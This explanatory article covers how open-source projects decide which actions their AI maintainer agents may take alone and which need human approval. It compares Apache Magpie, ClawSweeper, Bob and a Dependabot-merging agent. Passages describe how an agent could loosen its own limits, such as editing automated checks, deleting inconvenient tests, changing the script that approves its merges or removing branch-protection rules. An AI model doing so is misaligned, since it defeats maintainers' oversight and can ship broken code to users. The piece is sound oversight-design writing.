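# When an AI maintainer must hand a decision to human maintainers in an open-source project

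## What is an AI maintainer, and what does it mean for it to escalate?

An AI maintainer is an AI agent that an open-source project has authorised to do some of a maintainer's work, such as sorting bug reports, reviewing proposed changes, closing items or merging code. It escalates when it stops before acting and passes the decision to a human maintainer, a person with authority over the project's code, releases or community. However, Apache Magpie's *Principles of agentic interaction for open-source maintainers* (2026), the rules of one framework for such agents, defines a maintainer as a person and excludes bots and agents.

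### How an open-source project decides

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute the code. A project keeps its code in a repository, often on a hosting platform such as GitHub, where everybody can see it but few people can change it. Users open issues to report bugs or ask for features. Someone who wants to change the code copies the repository, edits the copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review. Automated checks then build the software, test it and look for style errors. A human maintainer reads the change, may ask for corrections, and then merges it (accepts it into the project's code) or declines it. Most users receive the change only later, when a maintainer publishes a release, a numbered version that other programs download.

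Many projects also protect their main branch of code, so the platform refuses a merge until a second person has reviewed it. *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, an essay by the creator of the software libraries Cobra and Afero, explains that people make mistakes. A second reader catches some of them. The essay's author can now have an AI write or review the change, and the platform still counts the branch as protected.

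GitHub uses roles to control who can do what. Before 2019 it had only read, write and admin roles, so a project that wanted help closing old reports also had to let the helper change the source code. *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (GitHub, 2019) announced two more roles, triage and maintain, to separate these jobs.

Roles determine who can merge a change, but projects have different customs about who should decide. In some, a lead maintainer, often the founder, makes the final decision; programmers call this person a "benevolent dictator". Others make code owners responsible for certain files, discuss a change until nobody objects, or vote. To amend its principles, Apache Magpie requires at least 72 hours, three votes in favour from members of its governing committee and no valid veto. A veto is valid only if it includes a technical reason. The project also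 rules out "lazy consensus", the common convention that silence means consent.

Few projects keep their governance rules in a dedicated file. Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Governance in Practice*, searched 8,000 popular GitHub repositories for files with "governance" in the name and found 54 that had any content. The search missed rules kept under other file names, so the true number of projects with written rules is higher. Of the 54 files, 53 covered decision-making, but the same role title carried different powers in different projects. A newcomer learns these differences by asking around, but an agent told to "ask a maintainer" needs a written record of which maintainer to ask about which decisions.

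### Agents outside the project and agents inside it

An AI maintainer acts in the project's name, and its labels, replies and merges count as the project's own. Most public argument about AI in open source concerns outsiders who send in machine-written code. Their agents have no authority in the project, which can ignore their pull requests.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, handles contributors' use of AI separately from its own. According to Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI*, outside contributors must disclose their use of AI and stay responsible for every line, and reviewers close a pull request whose author cannot explain it. In mid-2026, the project began running an AI review tool, CodeRabbit, on a few of its own repositories. One of them, agent-sandbox, labels pull requests that have unresolved comments from AI tools.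 The label doesn't merge anything, but it can influence which pull request a busy reviewer opens next. Other projects use AI for more of their routine work. In Techstrong TV's *AI Agents Ease Open Source Maintainer Burdens*, Madelyn Olson of the Valkey project describes maintainers who use AI to triage pull requests and to backport fixes, which means copying them into older releases that the project still supports.

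### From fixed rules to agents that read

Software did maintainers' chores long before language models. The best-known examples are dependency bots such as Dependabot, which watch for new versions of the outside software a project relies on (its dependencies) and open a pull request for each. A maintainer sets the bot's schedule and limits in a configuration file. Some projects also have the platform merge updates itself once the automated checks pass.

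That rule's reliability depends on the quality of the checks. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024) classed 58.1% of the checks that ran on Dependabot's pull requests as builds and 17.2% as tests. These figures understate how much testing happens, because many projects run their tests as part of the build. But the paper also cites earlier work that found weak tests were common among projects taking in updates. A passing check may show only that the program still compiles. Dependabot also provides a compatibility score, the share of other projects whose checks passed after the same update, but *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) found these scores too scarce to reassure developers.

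A bot of this kind is predictable because it applies a condition written by a person, the same way each time, and comments in a discussion thread cannot change what it does. An agent chooses its next action after reading free text, such as the bug report, the code and the comments. This lets it handle a vague report that no fixed rule covers, but it also makes its behaviour hard to list beforehand and allows a stranger's text to steer it. A dependency bot's merge condition also determines when a human must step in. A project that uses an agent has to state this separately, for actions its maintainers may not have foreseen.

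### Four levels of authority

Projects tend to hand over authority in steps. The table lists each step with the lowest role that permits it, according to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*.

| Level | What the agent does | Lowest GitHub role |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Labels items, marks duplicates, closes issues and pull requests | Triage |
| Replying | Comments to contributors | Read |
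| Drafting | Opens a pull request from its own copy of the code | Read |
| Merging | Accepts a change into the project's code | Write |

Maintainers most want help with triage. When GitHub, which sells AI tools for this purpose, surveyed over 500 maintainers of leading projects, 60% asked for help sorting issues, though respondents also wanted the AI not to intervene unless asked. Triage includes actions with quite different consequences. Jarek, who runs agent-assisted triage on the workflow tool Apache Airflow, counted 66 actions in one day, including 21 pull requests marked ready for review, 5 stale drafts closed and 20 approvals for automated workflows to run. Approving a workflow is much more consequential than attaching a label because it can let a stranger's code run on the project's test machines.

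GitHub lets anyone with read access reply, but when a project's agent replies, it speaks for the project. Apache Magpie requires confirmation before the agent replies because it might talk past a maintainer who is in mid-conversation, or answer where a maintainer had chosen to stay silent.

A draft changes nothing until someone merges it, so the burden it puts on maintainers is having to read it. The creator of Cobra left a coding agent, Jules, running on two smaller projects while he went on a cruise. Jules could not see its own earlier pull requests and proposed the same fixes every day. He came home to more than 120 pull requests under his own name, which amounted to roughly five distinct changes.

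Merging is the level that projects guard most closely, and the one where the case for delegation is boldest. *The End of Code Review*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that agents verify every candidate merge so that contributors need not wait for a human reviewer, because contributions sit for weeks and projects die when maintainers run out of time to review. The bottleneck is real, but a change can be correct and still not belong in the project. The open-source project AutoGPT made its test requirements compulsory, and outside agents now write the tests and pass them. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* reports that AutoGPT now gets pull requests that work but do not fit its roadmap. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that many of maintainers' reasons for rejecting unwanted AI submissions were subjective, such as a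 judgement that the change was pointless. An agent could make such judgements, but it would then be deciding what the project is for.

On GitHub, an account with the write role can merge changes, create releases, and change the stored secrets that automated jobs use. A project that grants write access for small merges therefore grants these other powers too, unless it adds other limits.

### Three answers, two errors

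A project can set one of three rules for an action. Under "act and record", the agent acts and leaves a record that a human can read afterwards and, where possible, use to undo the action. Under "ask first", it escalates and waits for human approval, meaning a named maintainer's explicit consent to that one action. (The "Signed-off-by" line in many commits is a legal statement about where the code came from, not this kind of approval.) Under "never act", the agent may collect facts or prepare the work, but a human carries it out. For example, the release tools in Apache Magpie's *Modes* write out the commands for signing and publishing, and a person runs them.

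Since nobody can list every action in advance, projects group actions into risk classes by the harm each could do, and assign the answers to those classes. Within a class, the answer may depend on an escalation threshold, a stated condition above which the agent must ask. For example, the agent might have to ask before making an update that changes a dependency's major version number. A reserved decision always needs a human, however confident the agent is. "Ask first" also needs a default on silence, which determines what happens if no human answers. If the default is to proceed, the agent has permission to act after a delay.

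Any such rule can fail through a missed escalation, where the agent acts alone although the rule or good judgement called for a human, or through a needless escalation, where it asks about something it could safely have done alone.

A missed escalation mostly harms users. Cobra interprets the commands that people type into kubectl, the standard tool for controlling Kubernetes, and its creator warns that one careless merge could break Kubernetes tooling. A needless escalation takes up maintainers' limited time. Karim, Lu and Goggins (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Open Source Software Engineering*, review research on projects that depend on volunteers with little money, where burnout can lead to abandonment. Cobra's creator set aside a morning to review Jules's 120-odd pull requests, and Cobra itself has 118 open ones waiting for the same volunteer.

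Needless escalations also cause missed ones. According to Apache Magpie, a person who must confirm many harmless actions ends up approving the hundredth by reflex, so the approval no longer protects anything. Users of Greenkeeper, an early dependency bot, had similar problems. They merged only 32% of its pull requests, according to earlier research that He and colleagues summarise. After one update broke their code, they distrusted the next, and when notices piled up, they ignored them all. A project can use a formula to balance needless escalations against missed ones once it has rough figures for how often each error occurs and how much harm it does, but it first has to see how much those figures vary from one item to the next.

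### One day's queue

Larkspur is an invented library that reads configuration files for other programs. Three volunteers maintain it, and an AI maintainer goes through the queue each morning. One Tuesday the queue has five items.

When a newcomer corrects a misspelt word in the documentation, the agent can compare the two spellings, merge the fix and log it. A maintainer who disagrees can reverse it in a minute, so "act and record" fits. But a one-letter edit inside an installation command could send users to a different package, possibly one that an attacker controls.

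The next item is an update to the library Larkspur uses for dates. The checks pass, but how much that shows depends on whether Larkspur's tests cover dates at all and how far the volunteers trust the dependency's publishers. If the tests are good and the version step is small, the agent could merge the update and record it. Otherwise, it should ask the volunteers. An escalation threshold can define when it should ask.

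A regular contributor wants the parser, which turns a file's text into data, to accept a comma after the last item in a list. The code is clean and the tests pass, but the agent should still ask the human maintainers before merging it. Once users' files contain such commas, Larkspur has to keep accepting them for years, and one of the volunteers may remember turning down the same idea in a conversation that nobody wrote up. The creator of Cobra met this limit with his own tools, which could not determine whether a given pull request belonged in the project.

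The fourth item is a report from a stranger that a specially made file lets an attacker read other files on the machine. There is nothing to merge, but ordinary triage can do harm. Closing the report as a duplicate buries it, and a public reply confirming the flaw tells attackers about it before a fix exists. The agent should alert a human privately and at once, and do nothing in public. Delay also does harm, and a security report on Afero sat open from June 2025 until the maintainer noticed it while writing his essay.

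Last, version 4.2 is due. The change in the repository may be a single line that updates the version number, but publishing sends everything merged since the previous version to every program that updates, and the volunteers cannot recall those copies. The agent can compile the list of changes and run the checks, but a human should publish the release.

None of the obvious rules covers the whole morning. "Merge when the checks pass" works for the typo and perhaps the date library, but it also lets the parser change through and doesn't apply to the security report. "Ask when unsure" fails on the parser change, because the agent may be quite sure of the code and know nothing of the volunteers' plans. A size limit would allow the release and the poisoned installation command, which are both very small edits. GitHub's roles don't settle the question either, since an account with the triage role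 can close the security report but can't merge the typo fix. Asking about all five would do no harm on a quiet Tuesday at Larkspur, but on Cobra, with 118 open pull requests and 243 open issues, asking about everything would give the maintainer back the backlog he wanted help with.

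## What do projects allow their agents to decide today?

Apache Magpie requires its agents to ask a human about nearly everything, and accepts that this takes more of maintainers' time. Three other systems let an agent finish some of the work alone. ClawSweeper closes issues and pull requests for the open-source project OpenClaw, an agent called Bob merges its own changes into its own repository, and the Dependabot Janitor merges routine dependency updates at the company ZenBusiness.

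### Magpie: confirm every visible change

Apache Magpie requires confirmation for every "state change", meaning any operation that others can observe from outside the maintainer's own machine, such as a comment, a label, a merge, an email or an edit to a file that the repository tracks. Notes that the agent keeps in a temporary folder or its own cache don't count. The rule applies however little harm the change could do, so adding a label needs confirmation just as a merge does.

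A confirmation is an explicit act by which a maintainer, during the session, authorises one specific state change. The definition excludes standing approvals and approvals written into a configuration file. Magpie also forbids countdowns, in which the agent announces that it will act in ten seconds unless someone objects, so nothing happens if the maintainer doesn't respond. An agent may put several proposals on one list if the maintainer can accept some and refuse others. Once the agent has displayed every item, the maintainer may accept the whole list with one keystroke. This appears to conflict with the definition, which says that "yes to all" is not a confirmation. The difference seems to be that the keystroke covers only proposals already on the screen, while a general yes would also cover later ones.

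The rule for emails and chat messages is stricter. The agent saves a draft, and the maintainer opens it in their own mail program, reads it and sends it.

Magpie's reason for all this is that trust in a project rests on the people who put their names to its changes. An agent that triages 200 pull requests in ten minutes makes 200 state changes. If nobody confirms them, the maintainer has handed their authority to a program. But a maintainer who kept pace with that agent would have three seconds for each pull request. Jarek's triage on Apache Airflow was slow enough for a person to follow, but a rule that treats every action alike would not have singled out his workflow approvals.

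The one exception is that a project may let the agent merge a change without confirmation if the change belongs to a class on the project's list. Magpie's examples are fixes to code style, formatting, licence headers and broken links, and updates to approved dependencies. Security changes can't go on the list. The exception is off by default, and a project may turn it on only after working with confirmations for at least two release cycles and checking that contributors are better off. A maintainer must also be able to revert any automatic merge with one keystroke.

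Magpie justifies the exception by arguing that a human adds very little to a formatting fix, which is hard to dispute. Broken links are less clear-cut, because the agent has to choose a new destination that readers will trust, and a revert doesn't help anyone who has already followed the link to the wrong site. As with the installation command at Larkspur, a class of changes that sounds harmless can include a few that do harm.

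Magpie's own software must follow these rules, but other projects can choose whether to adopt them. Magpie plans to test them with two teams at the Apache Software Foundation and at least one project outside it, but has not yet done so.

### ClawSweeper: close on listed grounds

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own devices. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), its repository had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and more than 80,000 commits (recorded changes). The maintainers faced thousands of issues and pull requests, some from contributors whose automated systems had opened hundreds at once.

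Machine Heart's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day* reported that OpenClaw had a backlog of roughly 5,000 issues and over 4,000 pull requests in spring 2026, and that ClawSweeper closed about 4,000 of the issues in a single day. A person spending one minute on each would have needed almost 67 hours. The 4,000 figure is second-hand, and it measures speed rather than how many of the closures were right.

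OpenClaw describes its *clawsweeper* tool as a "conservative review bot" in the README. OpenAI's Codex model reads each open item, writes a report and recommends closing the item or keeping it open. The model cannot itself change anything on GitHub. A separate program with fixed rules checks the recommendations that the model marked as high-confidence against the current state of each item and closes the items that pass, without a human confirming each closure. The program starts every 15 minutes and closes at most 40 items before it needs a new access token, but it then queues another run, so the cap does not limit the daily total.

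The model may recommend closing an item on ten grounds. Two of them concern the code: the main branch already contains the change, or the reported bug does not occur there. Another applies when an item duplicates a second one or the second has replaced it. Three depend on time:

- an outside pull request has a low rating, its author never supplied the requested proof that it works, and nobody has touched it for 14 days;
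- an outside pull request has sat for 30 days as a draft, with failing checks or waiting for its author;
- an issue is more than 60 days old and contains too little information to verify.

The remaining four require judgement about quality or fit. They cover pull requests that are mostly unrelated or unmergeable changes, requests that belong in ClawHub (OpenClaw's separate home for add-ons), items that nobody could act on in this repository, and items too incoherent to act on.

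A sceptical contributor can test the grounds about code by running the program, but the ClawHub ground depends on what the maintainers want in the core product, which they may not have decided. OpenClaw partly allows for this. When ClawSweeper reviews a single item straight after an event, such as the opening of a pull request, by default it closes the item immediately only if the change already exists, the item is a duplicate, or the pull request is mostly churn, which is still a judgement. In ClawHub's repository and its own, ClawSweeper may close only pull requests whose change is already in the main branch.

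An item stays open if none of the ten grounds applies, and sometimes even if one does. ClawSweeper doesn't close maintainers' own items unless the main branch already contains what they asked for, and it never closes items with certain labels. An issue stays open while someone has an open pull request to fix it. ClawSweeper also won't close one pull request in favour of another that has conflicts or lacks proof that it works, which keeps it from discarding the better of the two. If anything about the item other than ClawSweeper's own comment has changed since the review, the recommendation lapses and the model has to review the item again. A contributor who disagrees can therefore halt a pending closure by replying, provided they see the recommendation in time.

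Other software may still close an item that ClawSweeper leaves open when in doubt. OpenClaw's guide for contributors, *Pull request review flow*, describes separate software that can mark an unassigned issue or pull request as stale after 14 days without activity and close it after 7 more. ClawSweeper might leave a bug report open because it deserves a maintainer's attention, and this software could close the report three weeks later because no maintainer had looked at it.

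For items that need a ruling, the model writes what OpenClaw calls a decision packet. It contains the question, the options, a recommendation and the name of the person who probably owns the decision. The model can also label an issue as needing security or product review.

OpenClaw restricts its agent more on security work than on product work. Under *clawsweeper*, a September 2026 skill file (text that an agent loads before a task), vulnerability reports, leaked keys and similar matters went to the project's central security handling. But if a maintainer had already asked ClawSweeper to repair a pull request and ClawSweeper's review then found a security problem, the tool could attempt a repair. The merge stayed blocked until a later review found no problems, but ClawSweeper did that review too, so a human did not necessarily look at the problem.

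OpenClaw has an optional policy for product decisions, which is off by default. It lets ClawSweeper recommend closing an outsider's pull request for a new feature that works and comes with good proof, on the ground that no maintainer has confirmed that the project wants it. Any sign of a maintainer's interest prevents the closure. Turning the policy on would make rejection the default when maintainers say nothing, and in a queue of thousands, they may say nothing only because they haven't reached the pull request yet. Two other rules limit volume. One, also off by default, trims an author's oldest and weakest pull requests when too many are open. The other proposes closing any pull request with more than 50,000 changed lines before a model reads it, unless a maintainer has added a label accepting its size.

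### ClawSweeper's merges, and their end

For part of 2026, ClawSweeper could also merge code. A maintainer wrote a comment asking it to "automerge" a particular pull request. The tool then reviewed the change, repaired what it found, and reviewed again, with at most ten repairs for each pull request. According to the skill file from OpenClaw, it merged only when

- its review had passed the exact version about to go in,
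- the automated checks were green,
- GitHub reported no obstacle to the merge,
- nobody had attached the label that calls for human review,
- the pull request was no longer a draft, and
- two project-wide switches for merging, both off by default, were on.

When the switches were off, ClawSweeper labelled the pull request as ready and left the merge to a person. A second command, "autofix", ran the same loop of reviews and repairs but could not merge the pull request.

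It is unclear whether the maintainer's comment counted as human approval. It named one pull request, which is more specific than a standing permission. But ClawSweeper could rewrite the code several times before the merge, so the maintainer had agreed to let it merge a version that did not exist yet. Magpie would not accept that, because its maintainers confirm a change only after seeing its final form.

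OpenClaw's *Review And Validation*, a handbook page for maintainers, restricted automerge to "trusted, bounded" pull requests. For work that was ambiguous, still changing or critical to a release, it recommended GitHub's merge button or an agent session that a person could steer. The contributor guide, from July 2026, describes a positive ClawSweeper result as "supporting evidence, not maintainer approval".

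By late 2026 OpenClaw had retired the automerge, autofix and repair commands. Maintainers can still ask ClawSweeper to review an item, explain its result or stop handling it. Descriptions of ClawSweeper as a bot that merges code are out of date, but it still closes items without asking.

OpenClaw's *Maintainer Handbook* also lists changes that even a human maintainer should discuss with the others first. These are changes to the first-run setup, new configuration options, the addition or removal of a plugin, changes to the main list of dependencies, anything related to security, large changes (roughly 30 non-documentation files or 5,000 lines of code), and anything a maintainer feels unsure about. The list is written for people, but it can also serve as a set of triggers for an agent to escalate. Software could detect most of them from the files in a pull request, except for a maintainer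 being unsure.

### Bob: merge by file type

Bob is an AI agent that runs 8 to 12 sessions a day and works mostly on its own repository, which holds its instructions, task lists, notes and tools. Its creator, Erik, is the only human reviewer there. The account of its merge rules comes from blog posts published under Bob's name, so all the figures are self-reported.

As Bob (2026), in *Earning Merge Authority*, tells it, the agent asked Erik on 6 March for permission to merge three kinds of its own pull requests without review: those that changed only documentation, only tests, or only the configuration of the automated checks. Erik answered "Continue." A script went live four days later. Before a merge it verified that

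- the pull request was in Bob's own repository,
- Bob had written it,
- it was not a draft,
- all the automated checks had passed,
- Greptile, an AI code reviewer, had reviewed it,
- every changed file belonged to an allowed category, and
- no changed file was on a list of blocked paths.

The blocked paths covered stored credentials, the agent's core settings and the two files with its operating instructions, CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Erik has to see any change to those two files because, although their file type is documentation, they determine how Bob behaves in every later session.

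The rules changed within a week. *Autonomous PR Management* (Bob, 2026), dated 16 March, required a human for changes to the automated checks. Blog posts, which the earlier policy had let through, now needed a human too, and so did architecture documents, as operating instructions already did. Bob could now merge changes to its internal tools, its task records and its "lessons", short notes that guide its behaviour.

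Barring the agent from editing the automated checks closed a loophole, because every other permission depends on the checks passing, and an agent that can edit them can make them pass. Part of the problem remains with tests. Bob's policy treats changes to tests as safe because the tests themselves would reveal a mistake, but a pull request that deletes or loosens an inconvenient test will still pass, though the Greptile review might catch it. The permission for internal tools raises a similar worry. When the script that decides whether Bob may merge approved one merge, it classed another script in its own folder as an internal tool. Unless the ban on changing "bot configuration" covers the deciding script, Bob could merge a change to its own limits.

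A file's type is also only a rough guide to how much harm a change can do. Larkspur's poisoned installation command would be in an ordinary documentation file, which Bob's path rules would let through. Bob is less exposed than Larkspur because it merges only changes it wrote, but an agent can still copy a bad command from strangers' text that it reads.

When the script can't tell whether a pull request is eligible, it returns "not eligible" and the pull request waits for Erik. Bob reasons that Erik can end a needless wait with one click, while the harm from an unwanted merge is harder to measure. An early bug caused such needless waits. The script counted comments from Greptile's earlier reviews as unresolved even after Bob had fixed the problems and a later review had found nothing wrong, so it sent those pull requests to Erik. Nobody noticed for a while because the script didn't report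 the reason for its result.

Bob reports that the share of sessions that ended blocked, mostly on a review, fell from 50% to 20%. This is weak evidence, because the 20% comes from ten sessions, about a day's work, and the post is dated the day the script went live. The rate had also been 15–20% in January and as high as 85% in February, so it varied widely before the script existed. The claim of no bad merges covers the same ten sessions. The episode does provide a written policy specific enough for a program to apply, and a record of which parts its owners had changed their minds about six days later.

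Bob is still not allowed to merge into the shared repositories of gptme, the software it runs on. Other people depend on those repositories, and pull requests to them go to a human.

### The Dependabot Janitor: merge if the tests would notice

ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes how the Janitor goes through pull requests from Dependabot each night. The Janitor works inside a company, so it is not an AI maintainer of an open-source project, but most open-source projects also have to handle Dependabot's pull requests.

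A conventional program first filters out repositories whose teams have not signed up, pull requests that a team has excluded, and updates above the version step that the team allows. The AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, receives the rest. It may merge patch and minor updates, the two smaller steps in the usual version numbering, if the required checks pass and it judges that they would catch a fault in the code that the update affects. It never merges a major update, but it reads the list of breaking changes, searches the company's code for uses of what changed, and recommends merging or holding. It may also approve the pull request, and where a repository requires only one approving review, a person could then merge the major update into the main branch with a single click.

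The Janitor judges whether the tests cover an update, whereas the automatic merging that many projects already use only requires them to pass. In one ZenBusiness repository, hundreds of tests passed on every pull request, but the agent found that none of them touched the database modules, which the update would affect. A human reviewer would have seen green checks and a two-line change. Larkspur's date library needs the same inspection.

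The Janitor "parks" a pull request when it can't answer or can't work out which parts of the code an update affects. It explains why in a comment, attaches a label, and ignores the pull request until someone removes the label. If nobody does, the old version stays in place.

In seven weeks, across some thirty repositories, the Janitor merged about 250 updates without a human, fewer than one in four, and handed back more than 800. Teams had cleared about 245 of those with the help of the agent's explanations, leaving more than 550 to clear.

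ZenBusiness admits that it has no evaluation of the agent's judgement. It argues that wrongly parking an update does little harm, because the update only gets the human review it would have needed anyway. That is mostly fair, though a security fix may be left waiting among 550 updates. The argument also applies only when the agent is unsure. If the agent overrates a test suite, it has no doubts and the merge goes ahead.

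One case suggests how that might happen, although the agent there erred on the side of caution. The Janitor put updates to a WordPress repository on hold because the only check it could find was a security scanner. The team also used a service called Tugboat, which set up a live preview of each change for a person to click through. The agent missed it because it had looked only at the repository's workflow files, which don't mention Tugboat. When an engineer pointed this out, the agent acknowledged the omission but still declined, because a preview shows that a change can run but not whether it runs correctly. Both refusals were reasonable, but the agent made the first without knowing how the team reviewed its work.

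### The rules side by side

| System | What the agent does alone | What brings in a human | What happens in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | Reads, analyses and drafts; merges listed classes only if a project has turned on the exception | Any change that others can see | The agent waits, and without an answer nothing happens |
| ClawSweeper | Reviews, labels and comments; closes items on ten grounds | A need for a ruling, a security matter, a maintainer's "stop" command; all merges since the end of automerge | The item stays open, though a separate timer may close it |
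| Bob | Merges its own tests, ordinary documentation, task records, lessons and internal tools | Blocked files, changes to automated checks, public posts, other repositories | The pull request is ineligible and waits for Erik |
| Dependabot Janitor | Merges patch and minor updates where it trusts the tests | Major updates, failing checks, weak tests | It parks the update with an explanation and leaves it alone |

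All four do nothing when in doubt, but they differ much more in what they count as doubtful. Magpie's agent needs no judgement to decide when to ask, because it can easily tell whether others can see a change. Bob's rule about file types is nearly as mechanical. ClawSweeper relies on an AI model's opinion of an issue, and the Janitor on a model's opinion of a test suite, so both can handle cases that a fixed rule would have to hand to a person.

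None of them would merge Larkspur's new parser feature unasked. Magpie would ask, ClawSweeper no longer merges, and Bob and the Janitor do merge, but Bob handles only its own work and the Janitor only Dependabot's. Even the newcomer's typo correction would not be merged automatically. Magpie would ask about it by default, ClawSweeper would review it and leave it for a maintainer, and Bob and the Janitor would not touch it because a stranger wrote it. Bob and the Janitor each accept changes from a single known source, which removes most of the risk of a hostile contributor but also excludes most of the queue that a busy open-source project wants help with. Of these systems, only ClawSweeper disposes of strangers' work in bulk, and it does so by closing items, which a maintainer can reopen if somebody notices that they should not have been closed.

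### When maintainers use AI themselves

Rules for a project's own agent don't cover the AI tools that maintainers run under their own accounts, which are routine at OpenClaw. Val Alexander, a maintainer, told GitHub that he likes to have GitHub Copilot review any pull request that comes from an AI. Josh Lehman said it had become normal for a maintainer to edit a submitted pull request until it was right.

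The handbook accepts this and tries to keep the person in charge of direction. OpenClaw gives its maintainers three skills for their agents, for reviewing, preparing and merging a pull request. The maintainer should pause between skills and ask whether the work is going the right way. OpenClaw calls ClawSweeper and the automated checks "backstops, not brains" and warns maintainers not to use them in place of their own judgement.

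A merge of this kind appears in the project's history as a human decision. The person may have read every line, or may have read an agent's summary and run the next skill. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, and both satisfy a rule that requires human approval. To address this, Magpie makes the maintainer look at the final text of whatever the agent is about to post. It also warns against bots that comment under a maintainer's name, because readers cannot tell them from the maintainer. If a comment has to come from a person, that person must write it, or read the agent's draft and post it themselves.

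## Which decisions should always need a human's approval?

A project should reserve a decision for humans when a mistake would be hard to repair, when the decision is valid only if certain people make it, or when it could loosen the limits on the agent. As agents become more accurate, a project may be able to delegate more of its risky decisions. But accuracy doesn't give an agent the authority to decide in place of a members' vote, even if it could predict the result perfectly.

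### Six criteria

A decision belongs on the list if it clearly meets at least one of these criteria:

- nobody can undo the action;
- it reaches many users at once;
- it needs legal or community authority;
- it judges a person;
- it settles what the project is for;
- it changes the agent's own instructions or permissions.

People can rarely take back a public post, because others may already have read or copied it. Apache Magpie gives this as one reason for a human to review every outgoing message. A project that wants to require approval for fewer decisions can ask who would still be worse off after the maintainers reversed the action. Hardly anyone is worse off after they revert a clumsy rewording in the documentation, but if they withdraw a faulty release, everyone who installed it still has the fault. Publishing needs more caution than merging because it reaches more people, which multiplies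 the harm.

The type of operation is a poor guide to these consequences. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which describes settings on a platform similar to GitHub, sorts agents' tools by whether they read, write or delete. An administrator can let each tool run freely, require approval before it runs or block it. But correcting a typo and rewriting the release script both use a tool that writes. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) also advises organisations to decide for themselves which steps need a named person's sign-off.

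Decisions about people need a human's approval, partly because the person affected should be able to ask who decided and why. The relevant history may also be in private conversations the agent has never seen. Decisions about a project's purpose need approval because they depend on plans that no test can check, as GitHub's account of AutoGPT illustrates.

Settings outside an agent's instruction files also limit what it can do. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI Agent Governance*, tested GitHub's documented recipe for automatically merging Dependabot updates. His test repository had one check, which always failed, and no rule requiring it to pass. The recipe's command merged the pull request in two seconds. When he added that rule, as GitHub's documentation advises, the same command waited. An agent that could remove the rule could therefore merge failing code without changing its instructions.

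### Release votes

Some projects already require several people to approve a release. At the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, a management committee runs each project. Under the foundation's *Release Policy*, a release needs at least three votes in favour from committee members, and more votes for it than against. Before voting in favour, a member must download the source code to their own hardware, check the signatures, compile the code and test it. The vote should stay open for at least 72 hours so that volunteers in different time zones can take part.

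The procedure also has a legal purpose: it makes the release an act of the foundation, which helps protect the volunteers who worked on it. The foundation accepts the delay because it prefers "robust, reviewable decision-making over efficient decision-making".

The Apache Software Foundation counts only explicit votes on a release, so it doesn't assume that even the release manager, who prepared it, is in favour. One member can veto a change to the code by giving a technical reason, but nobody can veto a release. One likely reason is that a single objector could otherwise keep everyone's fixes from users. Apache Cassandra, a database project, is stricter and requires three votes in favour and none against. New projects in the Apache Incubator need a second vote by the Incubator's committee before they can publish a release.

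According to WordPress' *Repo Maintainers*, the AI team's releases need approval from a small set of named people rather than a vote, and they cannot be automated for now.

Apache leaves the decision to publish a release to people but lets automated infrastructure do some of the work, such as signing the packages. An AI maintainer could likewise build a candidate release, check its licence files and write the notes. It is less clear whether a member may have an agent compile and test the release and then vote based on the agent's summary, since the policy doesn't mention agents. If three members relied on the same agent, their votes would be closer to one independent check than to three.

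### Embargoed security reports

When someone reports a serious flaw, the people who know about it often keep it secret until users can get a fix, which is called an embargo. Kubernetes (2017) therefore took security releases out of its otherwise public process and created a team that quickly picks a lead for each release.

The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Project Security for Committers* describes a typical process for handling a vulnerability report. The project's team investigates the report and agrees on a fix in private. It consults the reporter about the fix, the announcement and the schedule. It then commits the fix, publishes a release, and announces the flaw with the release or afterwards. Until the announcement, even the commit message must not reveal that the change concerns security.

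An AI maintainer could break a security embargo while trying to be helpful. The Apache Software Foundation recommends that projects review most security fixes in public as usual but hide their purpose, ideally by including them in a general clean-up. An AI maintainer that doesn't know about the embargo might notice that the clean-up fixes a vulnerability and point this out in a public comment that attackers could read. It should therefore send any remark about security to a private channel, whoever wrote the change.

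An agent can also leak a private report just by reading it, because many agents send the text to another company's model. Magpie requires a project's committee to approve every model that may receive private reports. By default it trusts services at apache.org addresses, except the Apache foundation's own model service, which runs on rented hardware and whose administrators may see the traffic.

People decide when to disclose a vulnerability, usually together with the reporter. At Kubernetes, the Security Response Committee negotiates a date with the reporter but makes the final decision. It expects to disclose about seven days after the report if users have a straightforward way to protect themselves. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* lets a reporter or an affected party delay the release of a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Kernel developers release fixes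 for publicly known bugs immediately and publish details of a private report only with the reporter's permission.

AI has weakened the case for some embargoes. Linus Torvalds has merged new guidance on this, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*. The newer version of the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* tells anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. It also tells them to withhold the code that triggers the bug. Other researchers could likewise find a flaw that an AI maintainer has found in its own project. But far fewer researchers examine a small library than examine Linux, so Larkspur's volunteers might reasonably keep their embargo. They should make that choice themselves, because the agent can't take back a disclosure.

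### Who should approve each decision

The approver should provide what the agent lacks. A code owner knows the affected files, and the security team knows about private vulnerability reports. A second maintainer can catch the first one's mistake or notice that someone has stolen the first one's account. When a decision needs the community's consent, a vote can provide it.

When an agent writes a change and one maintainer approves it, only one person has considered it, compared with two when a person writes the change and a colleague approves it. In the table, "two maintainers" means two people in addition to the agent.

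| Decision | Criteria it meets | Who approves | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a release | Can't be undone; reaches many users | A vote, or two maintainers in a small project | Several people should test what users will receive |
| Merging a security fix | Reaches many users; may reveal the flaw | The security team and the code's owner | They can judge whether the fix works and what it gives away |
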